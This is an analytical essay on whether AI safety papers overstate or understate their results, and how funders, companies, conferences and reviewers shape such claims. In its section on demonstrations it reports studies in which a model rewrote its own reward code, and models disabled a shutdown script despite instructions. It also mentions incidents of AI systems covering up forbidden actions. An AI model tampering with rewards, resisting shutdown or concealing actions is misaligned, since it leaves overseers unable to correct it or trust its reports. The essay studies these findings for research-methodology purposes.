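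Unforeseen effects can also be harmful. Another commenter replied to Richard that open-ended curiosity was the main driver of AI progress until recently, and so helped create the dangers that safety researchers now worry about.

### The case against

Critics worry that readers, funders and officials will mistake a paper's motivation for its result. Examples include a reported policy memo that treated mechanistic interpretability as solved, but no one seems to have studied how often this happens.

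There is better evidence that researchers forget the conditions attached to a result. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021) traces how people cited a 2017 paper in which small additions to a text fooled reading-comprehension programs. The best program in that paper scored 39 out of 100 on one of the altered tests. By 2019 a newer program scored 69 on it, but researchers were still citing the 2017 paper as evidence about "current deep learning systems". If specialists forget which programs a paper tested, a funder could easily forget whether a paper tested the benefit. This is only an analogy, though, because Bowman's examples concern failures, not hoped-for benefits.

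The other objection is that a research programme can't correct itself if nobody tests its promised benefit. DeepMind's work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in early 2024 is an example. Nanda and colleagues now ask how low the reconstruction error needed to be, and how anyone could have inferred from it what SAEs can do. The team had no answer, so it couldn't use a better score to decide whether to continue. It doubts that it could have confidently given SAEs a lower priority without the later tests on practical tasks.

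This objection gets stronger as a research programme gets older. The first paper on a method can reasonably leave its safety use to later work, but by the fiftieth, someone should have tried that use or explained why it can't be tried.

### The dispute over pragmatic interpretability

Nanda and colleagues want interpretability researchers to start with a "North Star", a goal that matters for making advanced AI go well, and then choose a proxy task they can measure on today's models. The task is suitable only if success would make them more confident that they were getting closer to the goal. A proxy can still be misleading, as in the team's example of a lie detector that gets an excellent score by catching models that write "I should lie now" but misses strategic deception.

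The team lets researchers follow their curiosity for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, before looking for a task that shows whether they have found something real. Choosing the task after the discovery is practical, but it also lets researchers pick one on which their idea happens to work, so success is weaker evidence than it would be on a task chosen beforehand.

In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026), the blogger yogesh replies that this approach combines two different measures of success. One is whether researchers have learned how a model works, and the other is whether a method improves a result such as the detection of deception. Interpretability methods take extra effort because they use a model's internals, yet the second measure compares them with methods that avoid this effort. The blogger expects the second measure to gradually replace the first, and research to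 survive because it improves a result, whether or not it explains anything.

When a paper claims a safety benefit, it is fair to compare its method with simpler ones. If the simpler methods do better, that refutes only the claim of usefulness, and a discovery about how the model works may still be correct. A field that discarded such discoveries would make the mistake yogesh describes.

The proposal doesn't require this mistake, because Nanda and colleagues also accept a correct prediction as a proxy task. Researchers who think they know why a model behaves in a certain way can predict what will happen when they intervene, then check. The two-week limit is a more serious problem for deep research, since some explanations take longer than that to produce any prediction. The team says longer periods are reasonable where feedback is slow, and some of its members disagree about how much undirected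 research the field needs.

yogesh's main example is natural language autoencoders, which translate a model's activations into sentences. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can tell which part of an activation led to a given sentence, and that the sentence may describe something the activation doesn't contain. yogesh concludes that the method fails on understanding and might fail on safety too. The first conclusion is reasonable if understanding means tracing a mechanism, but the evidence so far is against the second. The method helped AI agents in the auditing exercise, and on the team's quantitative tests the descriptions became more informative during training for all three models it tried.

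Anthropic's recent shift towards immediate safety work only partly fits yogesh's prediction, because Lindsey reports that the interpretability team still works on the basic science of how models think and generalize.

#### What deep understanding is supposed to add

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), a personal statement by a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, gives two reasons to aim for a full understanding of neural networks. The first is an analogy with fixing software. A programmer can print a few values at a time and guess what is wrong, but using a debugger to look directly at what the program is doing often exposes several false assumptions at once. The second is that future AI systems will probably be very different from today's, and researchers who know why a safety method works have a better chance of knowing when it will stop working.

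The post also argues that researchers can measure their progress in this work. For example, they can replace a model's activations with the values their explanation predicts and see how much the model's performance suffers. Every existing technique scores zero on the strictest measures, so researchers use weaker ones and try to make them stricter over time. The post reports progress as well. In 2022 researchers explained a simple behaviour with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. Recent circuits for behaviours of roughly similar complexity need only about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison is imperfect because the new circuits come from models the team trained to be easier to interpret.

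These measures can show that an explanation is wrong, which partly answers the complaint that ambitious research can't correct itself. But they don't test whether understanding today's models will help with future ones. Researchers could test that by explaining why a safety method works on one model, predicting which changes in the next generation will break it, and then checking the prediction. The post argues for the benefit but reports no such experiment.

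One commenter doubts that full understanding is possible, because a person can't hold all the detail in a model and any part left out might invalidate the explanation. The commenter still wants the field to pursue most of these projects. Nanda and colleagues also say some researchers should follow their curiosity, though they think too many already do. They admit it's hard to tell how crowded the ambitious approach is, so this part of the dispute is mostly about how to divide researchers' time.

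### Demonstrations of bad behaviour

Some safety papers are meant to demonstrate a danger and offer no method for reducing it. Researchers set up a situation, often an artificial one, in which an AI system does something bad. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Anthropic researchers trained a model on a series of increasingly bad behaviours, then gave it access to the code that calculated its reward (the score used to train it). In rare cases the model changed the code to raise its score, and when it did, it often told the user.

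Such an experiment is an existence proof. It refutes the claim that models never do this, and one clear case is enough for that. It does not show how often the behaviour will occur in ordinary use, which depends on two things:

P(*b*) = Σ P(*s*) × P(*b* | *s*),

where *b* is the bad behaviour, *s* is a situation the model might be in, and the sum covers all such situations. A demonstration gives an estimate of P(*b* | *s*) for one situation. It rarely says anything about P(*s*), the chance that the situation arises. Suppose a model misbehaves in 40% of trials, but only one real interaction in a million resembles the experiment. That situation then accounts for 0.4 cases per million interactions, or 400 cases in a billion. Whether 400 cases matter depends on what the model does in them.

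How much a demonstration should change someone's mind also depends on how the researchers found it. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that models will someday behave this way in real use. If they will, any one experimental set-up has a 50% chance of producing the behaviour; if they won't, it still has a 10% chance, because the set-up is artificial. A success on the first attempt should raise the reader's estimate from 20% to about 56%. But if the team could try 20 independent set-ups and report any success, it had an 88% chance of finding one even if the behaviour would never occur in real use, so its success should raise the estimate only to about 22%. Authors can help readers judge a result by reporting how many set-ups they tried.

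The harshest critics within AI safety regard many of these papers as propaganda, useful for persuading outsiders but of almost no help in aligning very capable systems. Defenders accept that the results often don't surprise people who were already worried, but they object to calling the papers propaganda. They compare them to the Chicago Pile, the first artificial nuclear reactor, which in 1942 showed doubters that a controlled chain reaction was feasible. They also argue that a concrete experiment makes an idea easier to examine, and that practice on artificial cases will speed up research on realistic ones.

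The defenders are right that even if an experiment doesn't surprise some people, it can inform others who expected a different result. But the comparison with the Chicago Pile is imperfect. The reactor was a real example of the thing people were unsure was possible, while an artificial experiment with a language model may only resemble the danger.

A case of apparent resistance to shutdown illustrates the difference. Models were given math problems on a computer that would shut down before they finished, and they could disable the shutdown script. Some did so even when told to allow the shutdown. Nanda and colleagues read Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning and concluded that the model was confused, because it couldn't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When they added to the instructions that shutdown took absolute priority, Gemini always complied.

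The original behaviour was real, and a confused system that disables its off switch is still a problem. But the experiment was poor evidence that Gemini has a drive for self-preservation, and clearer instructions were enough to stop the behaviour. Confusion may not explain every model's behaviour, because the research group Palisade found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instructions. Nanda and colleagues could only speculate about why.

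Some dangers are already known to exist. Lindsey lists real incidents in which AI systems, including Claude, attacked people's computer systems or tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Another artificial example of these behaviours would add little unless it helped explain what causes them or tested a way to prevent them.

### Claiming too little

Authors can also mislead by making AI systems or their safeguards look worse than they are. Bowman calls this underclaiming and describes several forms of it in research on language processing. The argument still applies, although the models in the paper are long obsolete.

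One form of underclaiming comes from tests that contain only questions a particular model got wrong. If a model makes any mistakes, people can collect them into a test on which it scores zero, so the score doesn't show how able the model is. Likewise, if researchers build a safety demonstration by searching for prompts that make a model misbehave and keeping only those that work, the 100% failure rate results from that selection and doesn't show how the model usually behaves.

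Bowman also warns that underclaiming for a good cause can backfire. A researcher who worries about biased software might argue that the software doesn't work. A company that can see it does work will have less reason to believe the researcher's other claims, including accurate ones about bias. By the same logic, "all safeguards fail" is a poor summary of evidence that experts can break every chatbot but need far longer with some than with others. A company that believed it might not bother to install the better safeguards.

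Bowman suggests that anyone who reports a failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it was much weaker than the best available, and whether the researchers designed the test to trick it or a similar model. Bowman deliberately limits the rule to failures because developers try to reproduce successes in later models. The rule matters just as much for successes in safety research, because a lie detector or defence that works today may fail against stronger models or new attacks.

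### A test for readers

A reader can judge whether a paper's motivation is fair by listing the steps from its result to the promised benefit, then checking whether the authors say which steps are untested. The invented lie-detecting probe illustrates this method.

| Wording in the paper | Does it pass? |
|---|---|
| "Deceptive AI could be dangerous, so we study how to detect it." | Yes. It gives a reason for the research and promises nothing about the probe. |
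| "Our probe is an important step towards safe AI." | No. It implies that there are further steps but doesn't name them. |
| "More research is needed before deployment." | No. It could appear in any paper, and tells other researchers nothing about what to test. |
| "Our probe detects role-played lies. We have not tested it on unprompted lies or on models trained to evade it, and we do not know whether reviewers would act on its flags." | Yes. Each gap suggests an experiment. |

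The list of untested steps should appear close to the promise. If the promise is in the abstract and the list is in an appendix, many people will read only the promise.

A paper that lists the untested steps between its results and the promised benefit may still have a bad theory of impact, because the plan may never work or the list may omit a step. But the list shows later researchers what still needs testing. If those steps are still untested several papers later, readers should give the promised benefit less weight, however carefully each paper describes it.

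## Do funders, companies and conferences reward larger safety claims?

Funders, companies and conferences probably reward larger safety claims, but nobody seems to have measured this. Funders ask applicants how their work will reduce risk, companies choose which of their safety results to publish, and conferences favour new methods that beat old ones. These practices all help people who promise more. Even if every applicant were honest, choosing the projects that look best would make funded projects look better than they are. But funders and companies have also paid for and published some of the results that most damaged earlier claims.

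### Who pays for safety research and who publishes it

A public tracker released in 2026 covers 55,794 papers accepted by ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS from 2019 through ICML 2026. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, sorts each paper by its title and abstract into one of four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. It classified 2,328 papers (4.2%) as AI safety. There were nine in 2019, or 0.3% of that year's papers, and 999 in 2026, or 8.3%. Interpretability is the largest safety group, with 657 papers over the whole period.

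The tracker also searches the full text of the safety papers for names from a list of safety organizations, training programmes and funders. A language model then checks whether each match is an author's affiliation, an acknowledgment or a passing mention. For 2026 the tracker retrieved 954 of the 999 safety papers, and 150 of those (16%) were connected to a name on the list. In 2019, five out of nine were. So most of the growth has come from researchers outside the specialist safety organizations.

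Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, is the philanthropic funder credited most often. Over all years, 120 papers credit it, only about 5% of the safety papers, and ten credit the next funder. Companies appear mostly as researchers' employers. Google DeepMind researchers wrote or co-wrote 107 papers, OpenAI researchers 74 and Anthropic researchers 51.

These figures are minimums. The search covers only the first page and the start of the acknowledgments, and the tracker's creators estimate that it misses about 10% of affiliations. Money can pass through an intermediary. For example, according to FAR.AI's *Grantmaking* page, a $12 million grant from Open Philanthropy funds FAR.AI's own grants, so a paper that names only FAR.AI in its acknowledgments doesn't reveal the original source. A paper with no match may still have had money from a university or a government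 agency. The tracker also leaves out preprints, workshop papers and company reports, where much safety research appears.

Because the model reads only abstracts, it also can't easily distinguish safety research from work that is only described that way. If researchers started adding a sentence about safety to work they would have done anyway, the tracker would count it as growth in safety research. This is unlikely to explain the whole hundredfold increase in the number of papers, but it could explain part of it. Reading the full text of a random sample could show how much.

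### What funders ask applicants to promise

Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, lists "Theory of change" first among its criteria. Under this criterion, the funder assesses whether a project has "a plausible strategy" for making a global catastrophe less likely or less severe. It advised applicants to spend no more than an hour on the first form, which it judged mainly on the theory of change and the applicant's track record and strategic judgment. It left most of its scrutiny of how a project might fail to the next round. Applicants could describe a project's benefit in an hour, but perhaps could not list every untested step needed to achieve it.

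In its 2025 *Request for Proposals* for technical research, Open Philanthropy offered about $40 million across 21 areas. It described two scenarios in which AI systems escape human control and told applicants that "we may ask you to connect your proposal to these motivations". The initial application was 300 words long.

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) makes similar requests. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* says that a proposal should "outline pathways for impact" and "go beyond incremental improvements to existing work". The institute's *Grants* page, for a smaller programme, asks for "clear pathways to impact". UK AISI also gives researchers reasons they can use to justify their work. *Learning Theory*, part of its research agenda, summarises each problem and then explains "Why this matters". One explanation suggests that a theory of training could let developers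 forecast when a model is likely to start scheming, and step in before it does harm. A mathematician new to the field could copy that motivation into a paper without having tested any part of it. Supplying these reasons helps newcomers join the field, as the institute wants, but many papers may end up repeating a justification that none of their authors has examined.

More than 800 teams applied to the Alignment Project's first round. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the institute shortlisted 101, helped them "sharpen their theory of change" and funded 60. Sharpening could mean removing unsupported promises or making them more persuasive, and the announcement doesn't say which was more common.

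None of these funders asks for exaggeration. They need some way to choose among proposals, and a written theory of impact gives reviewers something to check. A call can also reward caution by making applicants think about construct validity and negative results before they start. In its 2026 call for research on trustworthy AI, Schmidt Sciences asks for a "plausible argument" that success would reduce risk, but it also lists common reasons why proposals fail. These include offering a benchmark without a credible argument that it is valid, leaving out concrete experiments and baselines, and not stating "what we learn if it fails".

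The effect on published papers is uncertain, because a team can promise a lot in a proposal and then write a careful abstract. Comparing successful proposals with the resulting papers would show how often this happens, but most proposals are private.

### How honest applicants end up overstating their impact

Even if nobody exaggerates, a funder that picks the most impressive proposals will tend to pick those whose authors were too optimistic. Suppose that each applicant's stated impact is

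*S* = *T* + *E*,

where *T* is the true impact and *E* is a random error, as likely to be too low as too high. Both follow a normal curve with the same standard deviation, σ, and they are independent. Across all applicants the errors average zero, so the proposals as a group are accurate.

The funder now picks the 10% with the highest stated impact.

1. The top 10% of a normal distribution lies, on average, 1.755 standard deviations above the mean.
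2. The standard deviation of stated impact is √(σ² + σ²) = √2 σ, so the chosen projects state an impact 1.755 × √2 σ ≈ 2.48σ above the average.
3. True impact and error contribute equally to the differences between proposals, so on average half of this advantage is real and half is error.

Estimates of the chosen projects' impact are therefore too high by about 1.24 standard deviations of true impact. This figure depends heavily on the size of the errors.

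| Standard deviation of the errors | Stated impact of chosen projects | True impact of chosen projects | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5σ | 1.96σ | 1.57σ | 0.39σ |
| σ | 2.48σ | 1.24σ | 1.24σ |
| 2σ | 3.92σ | 0.78σ | 3.14σ |

The first two result columns are measured relative to the average of all applicants. The bottom row may be the most realistic for research whose benefits are years away, because people can hardly predict those benefits accurately, but there are no data on this.

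Statisticians call this the optimizer's curse, after a 2006 paper by Smith and Winkler. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a general formula, which for a funder becomes

overstatement = (1 − *h*²) × *s* × *k*.

Here *h*² is the share of the variance in stated impact that comes from real differences, *s* is the standard deviation of stated impact, and *k* is how far the chosen projects are above the mean, on average, in units of *s*. In the example, their product is ½ × √2 σ × 1.755 = 1.24σ, as before.

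UK AISI funded about 7.5% of its applicants. If it had chosen them on stated impact alone, and the errors in stated impact varied as much as real impact did, the funded applicants would have overstated their impact by an average of 1.33σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the errors. The true figure is probably lower, because the institute also judged feasibility, originality and the team, and its expert reviewers will have caught some of the errors.

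The table also shows that projects chosen by stated impact are better than average in every row. A funder that picked at random would avoid the overstatement but lose this gain. It makes more sense to keep choosing this way and expect less than the proposals state. In the middle row, the best estimate of a project's advantage over the average is half of what its authors state. To know how much to discount, a funder would have to compare what past grantees promised with what they achieved.

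Some errors probably depend more on the researcher than on the project. If some researchers are habitually optimistic, they will win more grants than equally able colleagues and make up more of the field over time. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) describes a similar process called "industrial selection", in which companies fund scientists who already hold favourable views and then don't interfere with their work. For example, systematic reviews by researchers with soda-industry funding are much more likely to report no clear link between sugar and obesity. The scientists may all be sincere, but the literature still shifts towards the funder's view. Most philanthropic funders of AI safety have no product to sell, but the same process can occur whenever a funder has a preference, such as one for ambitious plans.

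### What companies publish

Safety research can improve a company's reputation. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) argues that applied alignment work helped bring Anthropic's and OpenAI's research and products to prominence. It also argues that the companies best placed to see harm from AI products have financial and reputational reasons to play it down. Detailed records of a product's behaviour could reveal bias or privacy leaks and expose the company to lawsuits.

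To see what companies do publish, they collected 9,439 papers on generative AI published from January 2020 to March 2025 by Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and six American universities. Using a language model, they classified 1,178 as research on safety and reliability. The companies' safety work was mostly about aligning models and testing them before release. Only 4% of all company papers addressed topics from a list of high-stakes deployment issues, such as medicine, misinformation, persuasion and copyright.

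Strauss and colleagues call this severe neglect, but the universities' figure was only 6%. A smaller share of company papers than university papers covered misinformation (about 0.5% against 1.5%), but a larger share covered accuracy problems such as hallucinations (1.6% against 0.8%). The counts come from keyword searches of titles and abstracts, so they miss papers that use other terms. Strauss and colleagues didn't measure how strong the papers' claims were, and their data can't show whether commercial pressure or something else determined the topics.

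They did find that Google DeepMind published much less in 2024 than in 2023, and they cite a news report that the company may be holding research back for competitive reasons. A company's published work would understate its real protection if it kept its best safeguards secret, and overstate it if it hid safeguards that failed.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that a powerful industry facing regulation has an interest in denying risks and delaying action. A company could therefore gain by understating a danger as well as by overstating how well its own remedy works. An audit that combined both kinds of claim in one score might miss this, because the two would partly cancel out.

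Companies' claims tend to spread more widely. In Strauss and colleagues' sample, company papers averaged 78 citations and university papers 22. Several experts interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) questioned the rigour and neutrality of company research. One of them also saw prejudice against traditional academia, saying that some people in AI safety believe little good research comes from it. These opinions aren't evidence of whose papers claim too much.

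Companies also pay for other people's safety research. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a fund of more than $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropic donors. OpenAI gave £5.6 million of the £27 million available through the Alignment Project. OpenAI says its money doesn't influence selection and only funds more of the projects that had already passed review. That is a sensible safeguard, but it was OpenAI's choice. UK AISI's guidance for the first round, written before OpenAI joined, lets each funder score applications by its own criteria.

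### What conferences reward

*The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2021) examines how researchers justified their work in successful papers before AI safety was a common topic. The team coded more than 3,500 sentences from 100 of the most cited NeurIPS and ICML papers, half from 2008 and 2009 and half from 2018 and 2019.

| How the paper treats a need in society | Share of papers |
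|---|---|
| Doesn't mention one | 68% |
| Mentions one but doesn't justify the connection | 17% |
| Justifies the connection to some extent | 11% |
| Justifies it rigorously | 4% |

The practice of giving a motivation without testing it predates safety papers. In a set of 100 papers, 32 mentioned a need in society, but 17 of those didn't explain how the work would help to meet it. When papers mentioned real-world uses, they did so mostly in the introduction and rarely returned to them. Only two of the 100 mentioned that the work might have negative effects.

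The table also suggests that authors didn't need to promise a social benefit to succeed. Nearly all of these papers stressed performance (96%), and most stressed novelty (77%). Birhane and colleagues found that the novelty was usually technical and that authors seldom criticized other people's datasets, methods or goals. If conferences still have these preferences, they encourage claims like "our defence beats earlier ones" more than claims like "our defence will prevent disasters". But the study covers only highly cited papers, so it can't show which features helped them become highly cited, and its newest papers are from 2019.

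The share of papers with an author from a company rose from 24% in the older group to 55% in the newer one. Birhane and colleagues don't report whether the justifications in these papers differed from those in papers without a company author.

A preference for positive results can distort a field even more than a funder's preference for impressive plans. Suppose a new defence makes models slightly less safe, by an amount *e*, and experiments measure its effect with a random error whose standard deviation is also *e*. About 16% of the teams that test it will find an improvement by chance. The winner's-curse paper uses the same numbers for changes that an AI system proposes to itself, and finds that the accepted changes have an average measurement error of 1.53*e*. If only the lucky teams get published, their papers will report an average improvement of about 0.53*e* from a defence that does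 harm. Real conferences filter less strictly than this, but nobody knows how strictly they filter safety results.

Other researchers can correct such mistakes by repeating the tests, but the preference for novelty puts them at a disadvantage. Schaeffer and colleagues have proposed that machine-learning conferences create a track for refutations and critiques, in a position paper cited in *An Investigation of the NeurIPS and ICML 2025 Position Tracks* (2026). But conferences sometimes reward this work. In 2018, ICML gave a best-paper award to a study in which Athalye, Carlini and Wagner defeated most of a group of newly accepted defences.

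### Paying for bad news

Some funders ask for evidence that could count against the research they support. In its 2025 call, Open Philanthropy wrote that practical uses of interpretability "have so far been limited" and that interpretability methods have seldom outperformed those that don't look inside a model. It asked for work on realistic tasks, benchmarks that compare interpretability methods, and alternatives to sparse autoencoders, then the most popular approach. Stress tests of current alignment methods were among its favourite topics, so researchers who wanted a share of the $40 million had a good reason to look for failures.

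Companies have also published unfavourable results. Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of a year on sparse autoencoders, then reported that they did worse than simple probes. In a 2025 paper, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind broke twelve defences for language models. Strauss and colleagues criticise company research but mention Anthropic's studies of sycophancy and reward hacking as exceptions to the pattern they describe.

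Some of these results are weaker evidence than others against the idea that companies reward large claims. A paper showing that models flatter their users makes a company's product look worse, but it also makes safety research look more necessary, and the company promotes itself partly through that research. DeepMind's result is harder to explain as self-interest, because the team was reporting the failure of an approach it had chosen to pursue. Even so, we can't tell from published failures how many others stayed private.

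### Nobody has tested the link directly

No published study seems to have compared the size of safety claims in papers with different funders. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues, 2025) compared citations instead, using the acknowledgments of about 49,800 AI papers to identify their funding. Between 2018 and 2022, 12% of the industry-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of those with other funding and 2% of those with none. Industry-funded papers also cited newer work and were more likely to cite one another. The citation gap doesn't show that these papers made larger claims, since better-funded teams may do better research.

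*Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) found a conflict of interest in about one in three peer-reviewed papers on language processing, but says the consequences for research are not yet known. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020), a critique, sees a conflict between Big Tech and academics' research agendas "regardless of intentions". Both papers describe ties that could bias research, but neither shows that safety papers with such ties exaggerate their claims.

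A direct test would require fairly few resources. Someone could score the claims and evidence in the tracker's 2026 papers without knowing who paid for them, then compare the 150 papers that have a tracked connection with the other 804. If about half of the papers in each group overstated their results, the margin of error on the difference would be about nine percentage points. Even a larger difference would not prove that the funders caused it, because the two groups of papers may cover different topics or be written by different kinds of researchers.

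Funders could run a better test with their own records. UK AISI invited 101 teams to submit full applications and turned down 41. The rejected teams are more like the 60 winners than a random group of researchers would be, so comparing the two groups' later papers would help separate the effect of the money from the effect of who applies. With so few teams, the margin of error would be about 20 percentage points, and several funders would have to pool their records to detect a smaller difference. Comparing the two groups' original proposals would show whether the winners had promised more in the first place.

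## Can reviewers bring claims closer to evidence?

Reviewers can probably bring claims closer to evidence, because they can check whether an abstract claims more than the experiments show. Judging how much a paper matters for safety is much harder, and experienced safety researchers barely agree with one another about it. Most of the rules conferences have tried involve extra writing by authors, and nobody seems to have shown that this made their claims more accurate.

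### Statements and checklists

In 2020 NeurIPS began requiring every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, covering good and bad effects on society. Reviewers could flag ethical concerns but couldn't reject a paper for its statement alone. A year later the organizers replaced the requirement with a checklist, in which social impact is one item among many.

As noted earlier, authors wrote more about benefits than harms in these statements, so the rule gave them another place to make safety claims without having to provide evidence. Studies of the statements didn't test whether writing one made authors more careful in the rest of the paper. ICML still requires a statement but accepts a stock sentence that it supplies.

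The first item on the NeurIPS checklist asks authors whether the abstract and introduction accurately reflect the paper's contributions and scope. The guidelines warn that reviewers will view a "no" unfavorably, which gives authors a strong reason to answer "yes". On ICML's 2025 review form, reviewers had to identify any claims that lacked convincing evidence. Their answers are better evidence than the authors' because reviewers gain nothing from strong claims in the abstract.

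The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) accepts a paper if convincing evidence supports its claims and some of the journal's readers would be interested. The result doesn't have to be important. When the evidence falls short, the authors can add experiments or weaken the claim. For example, a team with a probe that detects lies well could delete the claim that it "makes models safer" and publish the same experiments. The rule helps less with a claim like "could help prevent a catastrophe", which no experiment in the paper supports or contradicts.

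### A journal for alignment

The Alignment Journal is a new journal for research on designing superintelligent AI that is aligned with human values. Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay run it as managing editors, and a board of eight senior editors decides what to publish. The board includes Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT, Benjamin Van Roy of Stanford and Google DeepMind, and Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical guarantees for safe agents. Philanthropic funds are paying most of the initial costs. When the journal announced its board in 2026, it was taking papers by invitation and planned to open submissions to everyone in October.

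The journal requires papers to be correct, improve understanding of intelligent systems, and be the most valuable thing for at least some alignment researchers to read now. To count as correct, a paper must also make each caveat as prominent as its seriousness deserves, in the abstract if necessary. Li and colleagues warned in an appendix caption that their unlearning method, RMU, doesn't protect open models. Under the journal's rule, that warning would probably have belonged in the abstract.

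The Alignment Journal's early plans are to pay reviewers roughly $500 to $2,000 per paper. One possible schedule pays $100 plus $20 a page, doubles that for an excellent review, and adds $100 for each week the review arrives before a four-week deadline. A standard review of a 20-page paper, delivered a week early, would earn $600. The managing editors regard payment as an experiment and may drop it. Some reviewers can't accept the money, including most people who work for government bodies such as UK AISI.

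Reviewers stay anonymous while they discuss a paper with its authors, so they can be frank. If the journal accepts the paper, it publishes the reviewers' names by default.

The journal's scope limits how much its reviewing can help with the papers discussed so far. The editors want claims that would still matter if any particular model, dataset or benchmark disappeared, such as a theorem or a precise conceptual argument. They decline most benchmark papers without review, as they do attacks and defences that don't engage with theory, and interpretability papers that report what a team found in a model but make no formal claim about what such findings can establish. Cohen and colleagues' proof about small changes to pictures might qualify, but most papers on sparse autoencoders, unlearning or jailbreaks would not reach a reviewer. The editors do consider rigorous empirical studies of misalignment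 in leading AI systems, and refutations of published results.

### Abstracts written by reviewers

When review is confidential, several experts may report on a paper, but readers learn only that it was good enough to publish. The Alignment Journal will print a second abstract next to the authors' own, which one of the reviewers will write for people deciding whether to read the paper. The journal suggests 150 to 500 words and asks the reviewer to cover caveats, weaknesses and the relationship to earlier work. It also tells the reviewer to describe a deficiency instead of just calling something weak.

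The journal's founders tried the idea on the proceedings of ODYSSEY, a 2025 alignment conference. One paper's abstract stated that "general capabilities emerge abruptly at a threshold model scale", which a hurried reader could take for a finding about real language models. The reviewer, Rif A. Saurous, explained in his own abstract that the paper analyses a mathematical model of how a network would best divide its capacity between tasks, and that "nothing is actually 'learned'" in it. He added that it is still unclear how much to trust it as a model of general intelligence. The paper had described its approach as theoretical, so its abstract wasn't false, but the reviewer's abstract is much harder to misread.

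Another paper's abstract criticized earlier proofs about a theory of rational choice for relying on strong assumptions. The reviewer, Daniel Herrmann, warned that the paper's own theorems rely on strong assumptions too. Someone who read only the abstract would probably assume they don't.

A reviewer could correct a safety claim in the same way. For the invented lie-detecting probe, the reviewer might write, "The authors tested the probe on equal numbers of honest and deceptive transcripts. If one transcript in 10,000 is deceptive, fewer than one flag in 100 will be right." The authors could keep their enthusiastic abstract, but readers would see the correction beside it.

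Authors and reviewers had very little conflict in the ODYSSEY trial. Conflict could be more common when a correction threatens a company's product or a team's main selling point. Authors don't have to endorse the reviewer's abstract, but they can withdraw the paper if they can't accept the wording, and editors who want to keep the paper may press for milder wording. A junior reviewer may also hesitate to sign a criticism of a senior researcher. Papers the journal rejects get no reviewer's abstract, and their authors can publish them elsewhere with the original claims.

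Nobody yet knows whether these abstracts change what readers believe. The journal could find out by giving one group of researchers only the authors' abstract and another group both abstracts, then asking each group what the paper showed.

### Two proposed rules and one sentence

Reviewers would find exaggeration more easily if authors had to state their claims explicitly. Lin and Liu propose a rule for interpretability papers that use causal language. Authors would state in the abstract whether they are making a causal claim and name the method that supports it. A numbered section would list the assumptions behind the claim, with the evidence for each. Authors would test each core assumption, analyse how much a violation would matter, or name a finding that would count against it. They would also explain how their conclusions would change if the assumption failed.

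Navaie proposes a code of eight principles for all alignment research. One is that authors should match the strength of every claim to measured support or proof. Another is that they should state what a result does and doesn't imply, under what conditions people can rely on it, and what new evidence should make them reconsider.

A sentence in the abstract of Li and colleagues' paper on WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, is useful for comparing the two proposals. It reports that RMU lowers a model's WMDP score while preserving its general abilities, and suggests that unlearning "may be a concrete path" to reducing malicious use.

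| Question | Answer under Lin and Liu's rule | Answer under Navaie's code |
|---|---|---|
| What is the claim? | A causal one: RMU lowers the score. | A measured result and a cautious claim about malicious use |
| What supports it? | A comparison of the same models before and after RMU | The scores, a comparison with three other methods, and a few attacks |
| What is missing? | The assumption that a model which picks wrong answers can't give a user the knowledge, and a test of it | A statement that the knowledge may still be there, and that the result doesn't cover people who can retrain the model |
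| What would change the conclusion? | Evidence that the model still holds the knowledge | A successful attack by someone who can only send prompts |

Lin and Liu's rule would have exposed the weak point in the first half of the sentence. Deeb and Roger later tested the missing assumption and recovered most of the knowledge that RMU appeared to remove. The rule barely applies to the second half, because "may be a concrete path" isn't a claim about what RMU causes. Lin and Liu also let authors avoid the rule by describing their findings without causal words. They wrote it for interpretability, so unlearning researchers would have to adopt it voluntarily.

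Navaie's code deals with the second half better, but its principle on matching claims to evidence would probably not have changed the sentence. For full marks, a paper needs clear measures, suitable baselines, enough experimental detail and at least one test of robustness. Li and colleagues supplied something for each of these, so a reviewer could give their paper full marks without asking for the wording to change. The principle on what a result implies would help more, because the authors would have to write down the limits themselves.

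A version that satisfied both proposals might read: "RMU lowers scores on WMDP, which may reduce misuse by people who can only send prompts. We have not shown that the knowledge is gone, and further training can restore the score." Li and colleagues could have written this without another experiment, because their appendix already showed a score recovering after further training.

### Corrections after publication

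Some exaggerated claims look reasonable given the evidence reviewers have. For example, ICLR's reviewers accepted the image defences that Athalye and colleagues broke in 2018. A reviewer would have had to invent a new attack to find most of the flaws in these defences.

Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in a 2025 position paper that machine-learning conferences should create a track for refutations and critiques. Reviewers will always let some flawed or misleading papers through, and conferences have no dependable way to correct them afterwards. The new track would give researchers a prestigious place to publish corrections. As an example, the position paper critiques a paper that ICLR had chosen for an oral presentation that year.

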